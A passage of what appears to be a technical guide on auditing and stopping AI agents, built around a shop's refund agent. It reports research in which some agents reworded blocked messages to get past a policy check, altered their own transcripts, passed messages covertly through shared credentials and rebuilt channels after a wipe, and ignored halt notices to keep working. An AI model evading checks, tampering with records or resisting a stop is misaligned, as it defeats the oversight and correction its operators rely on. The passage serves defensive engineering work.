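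The log also needs to record refused calls. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell that the agent may have reworded it to get around the policy.

### Writing the entry before the call

The enforcement point writes each entry in two parts. It stores all the information available before the call, waits for confirmation that the log has saved it, and only then sends the refund. When the payment company replies, the enforcement point adds the result as a second part and leaves the first unchanged.

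If the registry wrote the whole log entry after the call, a crash just after a refund was paid would leave the refund unrecorded. Databases avoid the same problem with write-ahead logging, in which they save a description of each change before making it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorization gateway that also logs each decision before any side effect can occur.

If an entry has no outcome, the result is unknown. The reply may have been lost, the enforcement point may have crashed before sending the refund, or the call may still be running. Staff shouldn't treat the entry as a failure and pay the customer again by hand. The enforcement point can query the refund's status and add the answer to the log. If an entry still has no outcome after a few minutes, the tool's owner should get an alert.

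Nian and colleagues point out that a missing log entry can mean either that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it, and suggest marking the start and end of each step. *Mandato* (2026) describes a planned test for gaps that involves restarting its proxy and cutting off its decision service, then counting how many of the calls that reached the tools have a log record. The target is 100%, and any gap would count as a defect.

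### Why the agent can't keep its own log

Most coding agents already save a transcript of their work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that saves each conversation and logs file changes so that the user can reverse them. It doesn't save its sub-agents' messages. These records help a developer resume or undo work, but an auditor needs a more independent record.

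In an operating system, a protected core called the kernel writes the audit trail, and the programs under audit can't change it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found no such separation in three popular coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each agent writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. In tests with permission checks bypassed, two of the three altered their transcripts, and only an unrelated filter stopped the third. All three also accepted a forged record when they resumed a session. An attacker who controls such an agent may therefore be able to change the record of what it did. The tests covered particular versions and don't show how often such tampering happens in practice.

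Records can be wrong even when no one has attacked the system. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, though the records looked complete. The missing calls were in model replies that SWE-agent had rejected, for example because they contained several calls at once, and it saved neither the replies nor its rejections.

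Dai and colleagues then made another harness falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's own tamper check detected none of the changes, but comparing the record with a second log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. In a further test, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

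Careful reading worked much less well. One AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but a reader with only one account of events has no other account to check it against.

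The enforcement point is well suited to keeping an independent log because every call passes through it and the agent cannot access its storage. The enforcement point's login should let it add log entries but not change or delete them.

### A hash chain over three entries

A database administrator or an intruder might still alter the log. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software computes the entry's own hash from its content and that earlier hash:

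own hash = H(content, previous hash)

H is a standard function such as SHA-256. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $30 for a kettle | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Refund of $80 for a coffee machine | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Email confirming the $80 refund | 7c09 | e2b8 |

Suppose an intruder changes the $80 in entry 2 to $8:

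1. A checker recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 5d31, which doesn't match the stored 7c09.
2. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash with 5d31, entry 3 still gives 7c09 as the previous hash, so the link between the two entries fails.
3. If the intruder corrects that link and recomputes the hash of entry 3, it changes from e2b8 to b6e4. The chain is then consistent again, and the checker finds nothing wrong.

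A chain alone therefore exposes a partial change but not a full rewrite. It also doesn't show when someone has deleted entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Signing the entries with a secret key stops an intruder who can reach only the database from forging them, but not one who controls the computer that holds the key.

To fix this, the enforcement point sends a checkpoint at regular intervals to an outside witness, such as the shop's accountant or a timestamping service. The checkpoint contains the latest hash and the number of entries. If the witness has "3 entries, e2b8" on file, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match it.

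Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. Storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 events caught those too. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log, but publishing the batch hashes on a blockchain exposed it in all ten cases.

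Checkpoints protect only the entries logged before them. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey pointed out in 1999 that once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust the new entries. If the computer logs one event a second and makes a checkpoint every 100 events, the intruder could also rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of entries from before the takeover.

Publishing at that rate would cost about $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The shop probably doesn't need either network. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a public blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral witness.

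Recording calls takes little computing time or storage. Their full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At 10,000 calls a day, it would fill about 5 megabytes daily. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. These tests leave out most of the time needed to reach a separate log server. Nian and colleagues report a more complete figure for Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that also produces signed and chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call for the network trip and policy check. A model typically takes at least a second to respond, so few users would notice the added delay.

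### Finding calls that nobody logged

Even a perfect chain can't reveal a call that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway has delivered four.

Zhao proposes that anyone making a claim about an agent should first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records and how to reach a verdict. Suppose the shop claims that an employee approved every refund above $50 in November. One such refund with no recorded approval disproves this if the approval records are complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the shop also has to show that no refund is missing from its log. If it has lost an hour of approval records, Zhao would call the refunds from that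 hour undecidable, not violations.

The payment company's statement is a suitable second record because the shop doesn't write it. A program can compare the two every day.

| On the statement | In the shop's log | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | No entry | A call that bypassed the enforcement point |
| No refund | An entry with a successful outcome | A false success message, or a payment that hasn't settled |
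| No refund | An entry with no outcome | A request that probably never arrived |
| A different amount | An entry with a successful outcome | A fault in the tool, or an altered entry |

The agent needs its own credential at the payment company for refunds. Otherwise, a refund that an employee made by hand would look like a bypass. Zhao's example has this problem, since a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. The shop can compare its log with the mail server's log for emails, and with the database's change history for staff notes.

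### Privacy, retention and deletion

A log that records the full arguments and results of every call becomes a second copy of the customer database. Agent transcripts can duplicate data in the same way. Li and colleagues found that web content stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs they checked, and that deleting an agent's note left a copy of its text in the transcript.

The simplest protection is to leave out data that no rule depends on, such as card details. But leaving out too much makes some checks impossible. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity includes the requested action among its minimum log fields, but not arguments such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields couldn't check whether each message went to the customer's own address. The shop could log the customer number and whether the addresses matched, but the auditor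 would then have to trust the enforcement point's comparison.

Where the full content matters, the shop can encrypt it and store it separately, keeping only its hash in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But they derive these keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains that key can read every event in the batch.

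This arrangement also lets the shop delete an entry's content. Removing the whole entry would break the hash chain, but destroying its encryption key makes the content unreadable while the hashes still match. Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted content and keeps the row. Sharma and Shah want deletions to leave evidence, so the shop should add an entry stating who ordered the deletion, when, and which entries it affected.

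Destroying one event's key doesn't erase its data if someone can derive the key again from the batch key, and destroying the batch key would erase other customers' data too. A shop that expects deletion requests would do better to create an independent random key for each customer and, when deleting, destroy every copy of it, including backups. Hashes can also reveal short texts such as home addresses, because anyone can hash likely addresses until one matches. Adding a random value to the text before hashing, and destroying that value along with the key, prevents this.

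Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That depends partly on whether the remaining details, such as a customer number and a time, still identify someone. Two retention periods therefore make sense, a short one for the content and a longer one for the bare entries. The shop might delete the content once customers can no longer dispute a payment, unless a dispute is still open.

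### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The provider must build in this logging. A provider is an organisation or person that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

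The duty doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it is currently set to apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and from August 2, 2028 to systems under Annex I. The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Annex I systems are AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

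Both dates were originally set earlier, with August 2, 2026 as the general starting date. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives late technical standards as one reason. In late September, Zhao found that the international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and its European counterpart was still awaiting approval.

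Article 12 probably doesn't cover the shop's service agent, because paying refunds isn't one of the listed uses, but it would probably cover an agent that screens the shop's job applicants. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't require a hash chain or an independent writer, so a company could comply and still lack a log that would settle a dispute.

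### A log that somebody reads

Suppose a hijacked agent pays out 20 refunds of $25 every day. Each refund is below the approval threshold and has a complete log entry, and the total stays within the daily cap of $500. If nobody checks the log until the quarterly accounts are due 90 days later, the shop will have lost $45,000. A manager who checked the totals each morning might have stopped it after a day or two.

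Nobody can read every entry, so programs should do the routine checks, such as reporting differences from the payment company's statement, entries without outcomes, repeated refusals and agents that reach their cap several days in a row. The returns manager, who owns the tool, can then review these reports and a small sample of ordinary refunds.

Separate fields make such searches much more precise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check that had dealt with it. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search on the right field returned only that entry. They designed the failure and the searches themselves, so a real investigation would be messier.

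A company can measure how well it monitors its log by recording the time between each violation and its discovery, which Nian and colleagues call audit detection latency. In the hijacked agent example, each day of delay costs the shop another $500.

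## Pausing tools and withdrawing permission

When a morning report shows that one service agent has hit its $500 refund cap three days in a row, the shop has to switch something off, and it has four ways to do so.

| Control | Effect in the shop | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a tool | The enforcement point refuses `issue_refund` for every agent | All other tools, and any refund already sent |
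| Pause an agent | The enforcement point refuses every call from that agent, which keeps its place in the task | Other agents, and work it has already handed to them or to other companies |
| Stop a run | The current task ends and can't resume | The agent's next task, which starts with the same permissions |
| Revoke a permission | The agent's refund credential stops working for good | The agent's other tools, and refunds the payment company has already accepted |

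A pause suits a first alarm because it is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. Stopping the run is better if the conversation contains an injected instruction, since a resumed agent would read the same text again. If someone has stolen the credential, only revoking it helps, because the thief can use it without the agent.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July in which stopping runs was not enough. During security tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages. After the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another message board within two days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

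A milder option is to remove some of an agent's permissions while it keeps working, which Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls narrowing. The shop could remove `issue_refund` from the suspect agent and let it keep answering delivery questions. Tallam's pauses can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. That is risky after an alarm, because the agent will restart even if nobody has investigated, so the shop's pauses should last until someone lifts them.

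### One pause and three pieces of unfinished work

The returns manager pauses the service agent in the middle of a busy minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The enforcement point sends a $40 refund to the payment company |
| 14:00:01 | An email about the refund goes into the outbox, to wait until the refund succeeds |
| 14:00:02 | A sub-agent with its own ten-minute credential for the delivery company starts arranging a pickup |
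| 14:00:03 | The manager pauses the service agent |
| 14:00:04 | The payment company pays the refund |
| 14:00:05 | The outbox is ready to send the email |
| 14:01:00 | The sub-agent is ready to book the pickup |

The refund goes through. Tallam uses "action commit" for the moment a call leaves the system, after which the shop can only compensate for the refund. The enforcement point should keep the connection open so that it can log the reply.

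The email is still in the shop's outbox, but the pause will stop it only if the outbox checks for a pause just before sending. If the enforcement point checked the agent's permission only when the email joined the queue, the email will go out two seconds after the pause.

The sub-agent is the hardest to stop because the delivery company accepts its credential directly. A pause at the shop's enforcement point doesn't affect it, so the manager has to ask the company to revoke the credential or wait up to ten minutes for it to expire. The shop could have avoided this by keeping the credential in the enforcement point and recording which agent started the sub-agent, so that pausing that agent would also pause the sub-agent.

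Work can also restart after a stop. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gives the example of an approval request that stays on screen after the stop, so an employee who clicks "Allow" a minute later runs the call. The software should withdraw open requests when it stops a run. It should also clear any saved instruction to continue the task after a crash, or a restart could resume work that someone stopped on purpose.

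Before the manager lifts the pause, the host should report to the model what happened to each call. Joshi warns that some software labels a stopped call as "denied" when reporting it to the model. An agent that received this report about the $40 refund might apologise to the customer for refusing it, even though the customer has just received the money.

### Actions that run during an approval pause

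Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined whether the pauses built into agent frameworks hold, and set four conditions for one that does:

- While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- After the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from the run takes effect.

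Khan inferred these conditions from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that its pause halts "graph execution". The frameworks do not formally guarantee any of them, and Khan describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect.

Khan wrote small test programs for six frameworks, without using a language model. Five of the frameworks support approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, supports review only after a tool has run.

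| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| A parallel action takes effect during an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| An earlier action repeats when the run resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| An action takes effect after a reported cancellation | All six; in the five Python frameworks, when the tool ran on a separate thread |
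| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The first failure happens when a model proposes several calls in one reply. If the service agent proposes an $80 refund and an email saying the money is on its way, the framework starts both at once. The refund waits for an employee's approval, but the email goes out and can't be recalled if the employee rejects the refund.

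To find out when this failure occurs, Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval did. The shop could therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by running calls one at a time whenever one of them needs approval, though this would slow some tasks.

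Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to produce parallel calls. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

The test put the approval on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another, so a failure was almost certain whenever a model proposed the calls together. A framework that attaches the approval to the action would pause that action and run only the other calls.

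The rate in ordinary use is probably lower. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the models mostly made changes one at a time. But when a task had two independent steps, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o issued both together in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing them are similarly independent steps. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, though none described an action taking effect while a person was deciding.

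Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause, cancels rejected ones, prevents repeats and refuses anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs carried out an action during the pause, and in separate tests it blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks. It added about one millisecond per write. These results hold only if no action can bypass SoundGate.

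The shop's enforcement point is already in that position, and it can do the same job if it checks for a pause immediately before it sends each call. Switching to a sturdier framework would solve less. Khan tested Temporal, which records each step of a job so that the job can survive a crash. Completed actions didn't repeat, but a parallel action still took effect during a pause.

### When the receiver may carry on

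When an agent has handed work to another system, the shop can only ask that system to stop. MCP lets a caller ask to cancel a long-running task, and so does Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that both kinds of cancellation are cooperative, so the receiver may carry on. This is reasonable, because it may already be too late to stop the work. But a reply confirming the cancellation shows only that the receiver accepted the request or tried to act on it.

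Even a cancellation that works may be too narrow. Zhan and colleagues ran the same multi-agent tasks with the controls built into A2A and LangGraph, and with their own system, AIRLOCK. They did not test MCP. In the runs below, one agent produced a faulty result, which an alert then identified. A run counted as clean if no protected action based on that result took effect after the alert.

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
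|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: quarantine everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: smallest sufficient cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Clearing those agents' queues would have helped little, since they had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions when the alert came. Returning to a checkpoint prevented the faulty actions but repeated 25 legitimate ones in the outside world.

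AIRLOCK records what each agent reads, traces faulty data forward and blocks the actions that data could reach. It uses both releasable holds and permanent revocations. In the comparison, every alert correctly identified the source of the fault, but real alerts may not. AIRLOCK also performed poorly at a larger scale. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean.

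The shop can apply the same idea by hand. If the suspect agent wrote a false note saying that a customer is owed $200, pausing that agent won't stop a colleague's agent from paying the money. The call log records what each agent has read, so staff can find every agent that read the note and pause those too.

### Knowing when it is over

After revoking a permission, the shop needs to know when nothing started under it can still take effect. This state is called quiescence.

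Zhu and Wang show why it is easy to conclude too early that an agent's work has stopped. In their example, an agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with another company. The operator's software receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and detects that the agent's process has exited. But a remote worker can still pick up the message and finalize the reservation.

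| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver confirms the cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | The work, or a task it started, finishes anyway |
| The process exits | One program has ended | A queue, timer or remote task continues |
| The token no longer works | New uses of that token fail | A credential derived from it still works, or a company completes work it had already accepted |
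| One company reports nothing pending | Its own work is finished | A message from another company arrives a moment later |

Zhu and Wang's method starts by retiring the permission, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every system that could carry out a protected action then installs a fence, a check that runs at the time of the action and blocks anything relying on the old permission. Finally, the operator accounts for everything those systems accepted before their fences were installed, and for every message in transit between them.

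The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". Missing evidence makes it indeterminate, and no amount of waiting changes that to quiescent.

A worker may also be doing legitimate jobs for another agent. If the shop's two agents share a program that books pickups, shutting it down to stop one agent would stop the other's bookings as well. Zhu and Wang would let the program keep running only under a permission that doesn't depend on the one the shop withdrew.

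The reported tests of this method were small simulations with no real outside companies. A scheduled action went through in all three cases that used cancellation alone or retired the permission without a fence. It was blocked in both cases that retired the permission and used a fence.

In the shop's case, the manager can wait for the sub-agent's credential to expire and then ask the delivery company for a list of bookings made with it. The manager needs the list because the company may have accepted a booking before the credential expired. If the company offers no way to look up a booking or refuse an old credential, the shop may have to record the state as unknown and warn the returns desk that a driver could turn up.

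### Withdrawn rules that stay in memory

Changing the registry doesn't change an agent's memory. Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of facts from earlier work that software searches for material to add to the model's context. If the shop once let agents give customers' addresses to suppliers but has since forbidden it, the memory may contain both rules.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question and had a model choose between a safe action and one that only the old policy allowed. The systems failed in three ways:

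- Cognee, langmem and mem0 did not record the withdrawal when they had to work it out from ordinary text.
- Zep often recorded it but didn't show this to the application.
- Graphiti marked the old policy as withdrawn, showed the mark and returned the policy anyway. Mem0 did the same when the researchers changed one of its default settings.

When tested directly, Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the withdrawn policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Shen and colleagues think this was because the old policies used more absolute wording. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%.

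Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out withdrawn records before the model saw them reduced the rate to zero. This filter works only if records are marked as withdrawn, so the researchers also built a guard that compares the returned facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810, and on some systems it withheld current policies by mistake.

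An outdated memory does little harm when the enforcement point can check the rule, because a call that breaks the rule fails. It is dangerous when only the model applies the rule, such as in deciding whether a customer's story justifies a refund. The shop should keep rules of this kind in one current document that the host adds to every task, and filter withdrawn rules out of the memory.

### Asking the model to stop

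Telling an agent to stop seems simpler than building controls to pause its tools or withdraw its permissions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested such an instruction on agents that were checking a server's health. After its first or second command, an agent received a notice to halt, issue no more commands and report back. The notice appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

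GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the job first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the notice in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. Obedience still varied widely between them, so the shop would have to measure it again with every new model. That is a reason not to rely on it. A well-trained model may also be right to ignore a halt notice in a tool's output, because the notice looks just like a prompt injection.

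Munirathinam also tested a program that scans tool results for the notice and ends the agent loop when it finds one. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs, whereas the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. The perfect score follows from the program's design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, so it mainly shows that the software worked with all six models.

That program would be a poor choice for an agent that reads web pages, because anyone could halt the agent by putting the notice on a page. The shop's switch should instead be a setting in the registry that only authorised staff can change. The enforcement point checks the setting before every call, and the model is notified of a stop afterwards.

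### Testing the stop button

A command can keep running after it appears to have been stopped. In all three attempts in Joshi's own harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect.

Joshi's test for a working stop can be done in five steps:

1. Replace the model with a script that sends prepared replies, so that every run is the same.
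2. Press stop at six different moments: before a request goes to the model, halfway through its reply, while an approval request is open, during a slow hook (a custom script that the harness runs at a set point), while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry.
3. Repeat the approval and slow-hook cases 30 times, because faults that depend on timing appear only now and then.
4. Confirm that no new tool call or model request started after the stop. Count them by sequence number, since two events can have the same timestamp.
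5. Confirm that nothing the tool launched is still running, that the model received a true account, and that the harness ran its closing scripts and reported the right exit status.

The repetition is worthwhile. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

The shop's test should also include a refund in progress, a queued email and a sub-agent with its own credential. Staff can run it against the payment company's test system and count the refunds there, because the shop's own log could contain the same false "aborted" message. They should repeat the test whenever they update the framework, since an update can change how it handles parallel calls.

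### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping an agent midway through a task can cause harm. If an agent exchanging a kettle has cancelled the original order but not yet placed the new one, stopping it leaves the customer with no kettle on the way. Stopping late can also cause harm, because a hijacked agent can keep spending until it reaches its cap.

Munirathinam's proposed standard would let a halted agent finish the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. That is sensible for an agent working as intended, but a hijacked agent shouldn't choose its own last step. The shop can write the closing steps for each task into the registry, such as restoring the order or passing the case to an employee, and have ordinary code carry them out. For planned maintenance, the shop can avoid interrupting tasks by letting current ones finish and starting no new ones.

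Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article covers the same high-risk systems as the logging duty, so it probably doesn't apply to the shop's service agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) observes that such requirements seldom specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

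Other laws leave similar gaps. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of them, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it.

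People don't always press a stop button when they should. Perez describes how a man became trapped in a Massachusetts escalator in February and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. But stopping an escalator unnecessarily can injure riders. Pausing an agent is easier to reverse than a fall, so the shop can let any employee pause an agent but allow only the tool's owner or a deputy to lift the pause or revoke a permission.

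No single company controls everything that has to stop. The developer of the agent software has to build a pause that covers parallel calls and sub-agents. The shop decides who may use the pause and, because it coordinates the agents, also has to track their work at other companies. The delivery company controls its own bookings and credentials. Before admitting `book_pickup` to the registry, the shop should ask the delivery company how to cancel a booking, how long a revoked credential keeps working and who answers the phone at night.

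## Testing that the registry's claims are true

The delivery company may say that a revoked credential stops working within a minute, but that claim is unverified until someone revokes a credential and tries to use it. Almost every other entry in a registry also needs to be tested. A registry can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Question | A failure in the shop | How to test for it |
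|---|---|---|
| Does the software follow the record? | The record requires approval above $50, but the enforcement point confuses dollars with cents | Send calls whose correct verdict is already known |
| Is the record true of the tool? | The record lists `search_orders` as changing nothing, but the tool marks each order as viewed | Read the code, and run the tool on a disposable copy |
| Can a call avoid the enforcement point? | A script pays a refund with a copied key | Attempt the same effect by every other route |

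A registry can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, all 738 of Waghmare and Sufi's rule checks passed, but the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so a wrong rule would have passed too. They didn't discover that a rating needed another condition until they made real Git commits and tried to undo them.

Rule checks are still worth running because they catch mistakes like the one with dollars and cents. They are more useful if someone works out the expected verdicts without looking at the registry. The returns manager could write down that a refund of $50.00 needs no approval and one of $50.01 does, and an engineer could then test both.

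### How often descriptions are wrong

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code. The study collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 17,030 of those tools had a description that could be checked.

The DCIChecker software gathers the code behind each tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model then compares the code with the tool's description using two prompts, one asking whether they agree and the other asking it to look for disagreements. If the answers differ, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons given for each.

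People checked 400 of the results by hand. Asking only whether the code and description agreed found 47.2% of the mismatches. Asking only for disagreements found all of them, but 21.2% of the flags were wrong. The full method found 97.5%, and 4% of its flags were wrong.

The 97.5% figure is too high for the full collection, because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools but only about one in nine overall. It missed 5 mismatches among the 200 unflagged tools. At the same rate, it would have missed about 380 among all 15,123 unflagged tools and found roughly 83% of all mismatches. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five misses.

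DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with a description. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise this to about 13%. In total, 775 servers (35.0%) had at least one flagged tool, and 183 of them accounted for 60.3% of the flagged tools. If a reviewer finds one false description on a server, the other descriptions on that server deserve a closer look.

Shi and colleagues sorted the mismatches into seven kinds. All the examples below come from real tools.

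| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The code lacks a promised function | A trading tool promises to ask the user before placing an order, but places it immediately |
| The code has an extra function | A tool that repeats a message also returns a secret key |
| The code does something else | A weather tool looks up exchange rates |
| The description is too vague | "Process some data" |
| Undeclared use of resources | A tool that returns a document's text also saves intermediate files |
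| Undeclared change | A tool that saves code also changes the file's permissions |
| Undeclared disclosure | A "local" PDF converter uploads the file to an outside service |

Missing functions were the most common kind, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared resource use, changes and disclosures together made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. These undeclared behaviors matter most for the side-effect entry in a registry record, but a missing function can be just as dangerous when that function is a safeguard, as in the trading tool.

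Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for this comparison. In a test with 280 artificial mismatches, DCIChecker found 263, while the best of four security scanners found 69. But DCIChecker needs the source code, so the shop couldn't use it on the delivery company's server. It also doesn't run the tool, so it can miss behaviour that depends on settings that exist only while the tool is running.

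### Testing by effect

Testing by effect means running a tool on a disposable copy of the systems it uses and comparing their state before and after. For `edit_note`, the shop could do this in six steps:

1. Set up a copy of the customer database with invented customers, on a network that logs and blocks every outside connection.
2. Save the contents of every table, the files on the server and the queue of outgoing messages.
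3. Call `edit_note` once, in the same way the enforcement point would.
4. Save everything again and list the differences.
5. Compare the differences with the side-effect entry in the record. The note should have changed, and any unlisted difference is a failure.
6. Discard the copy and start the next test from a fresh one.

Step 2 has to cover more than the note. If the tester saved only the customer's record, the test would miss a message to the warehouse or a change to a file's permissions.

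Waghmare and Sufi ran a few tests of this kind. Two previews of file edits did not change the files, and three simple queries did not change the rows of a disposable database. They also created a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, which left an empty internal table that the database had not had before. This result supported their decision to rate creating a table as compensable instead of restorable.

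A tester can also plant fake secrets and see where they turn up. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes placing a unique value in a server's settings and finding it in a tool's reply. Such a test would expose a tool that returns a secret key, even if nobody had read the tool's code.

The same work compared declared and actual network use. In 14 cases, a server declared that it might send data out but didn't do so during the test. In 4 cases, a server sent data out but the researchers found no declaration of it. In the other 10, they found neither a declaration nor outgoing data. The test may not have triggered the code that sends data in the 14 cases. The 4 are more worrying, although the software that interpreted the declarations may have misread some of them.

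*My Credentials, Please* (2026) applies the method to files, testing whether attacker-chosen arguments can make a server use files outside its proper scope. The tests use invented files and reset between cases. The testing software has to infer the proper scope from each tool's description and settings. A registry makes this easier because a reviewer has already written down what the tool may reach.

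Testing by effect can miss several kinds of fault:

- **Outside observers.** A test of `book_pickup` can show that the delivery company received an address, but it can't show whether the company passed the address to an advertiser.
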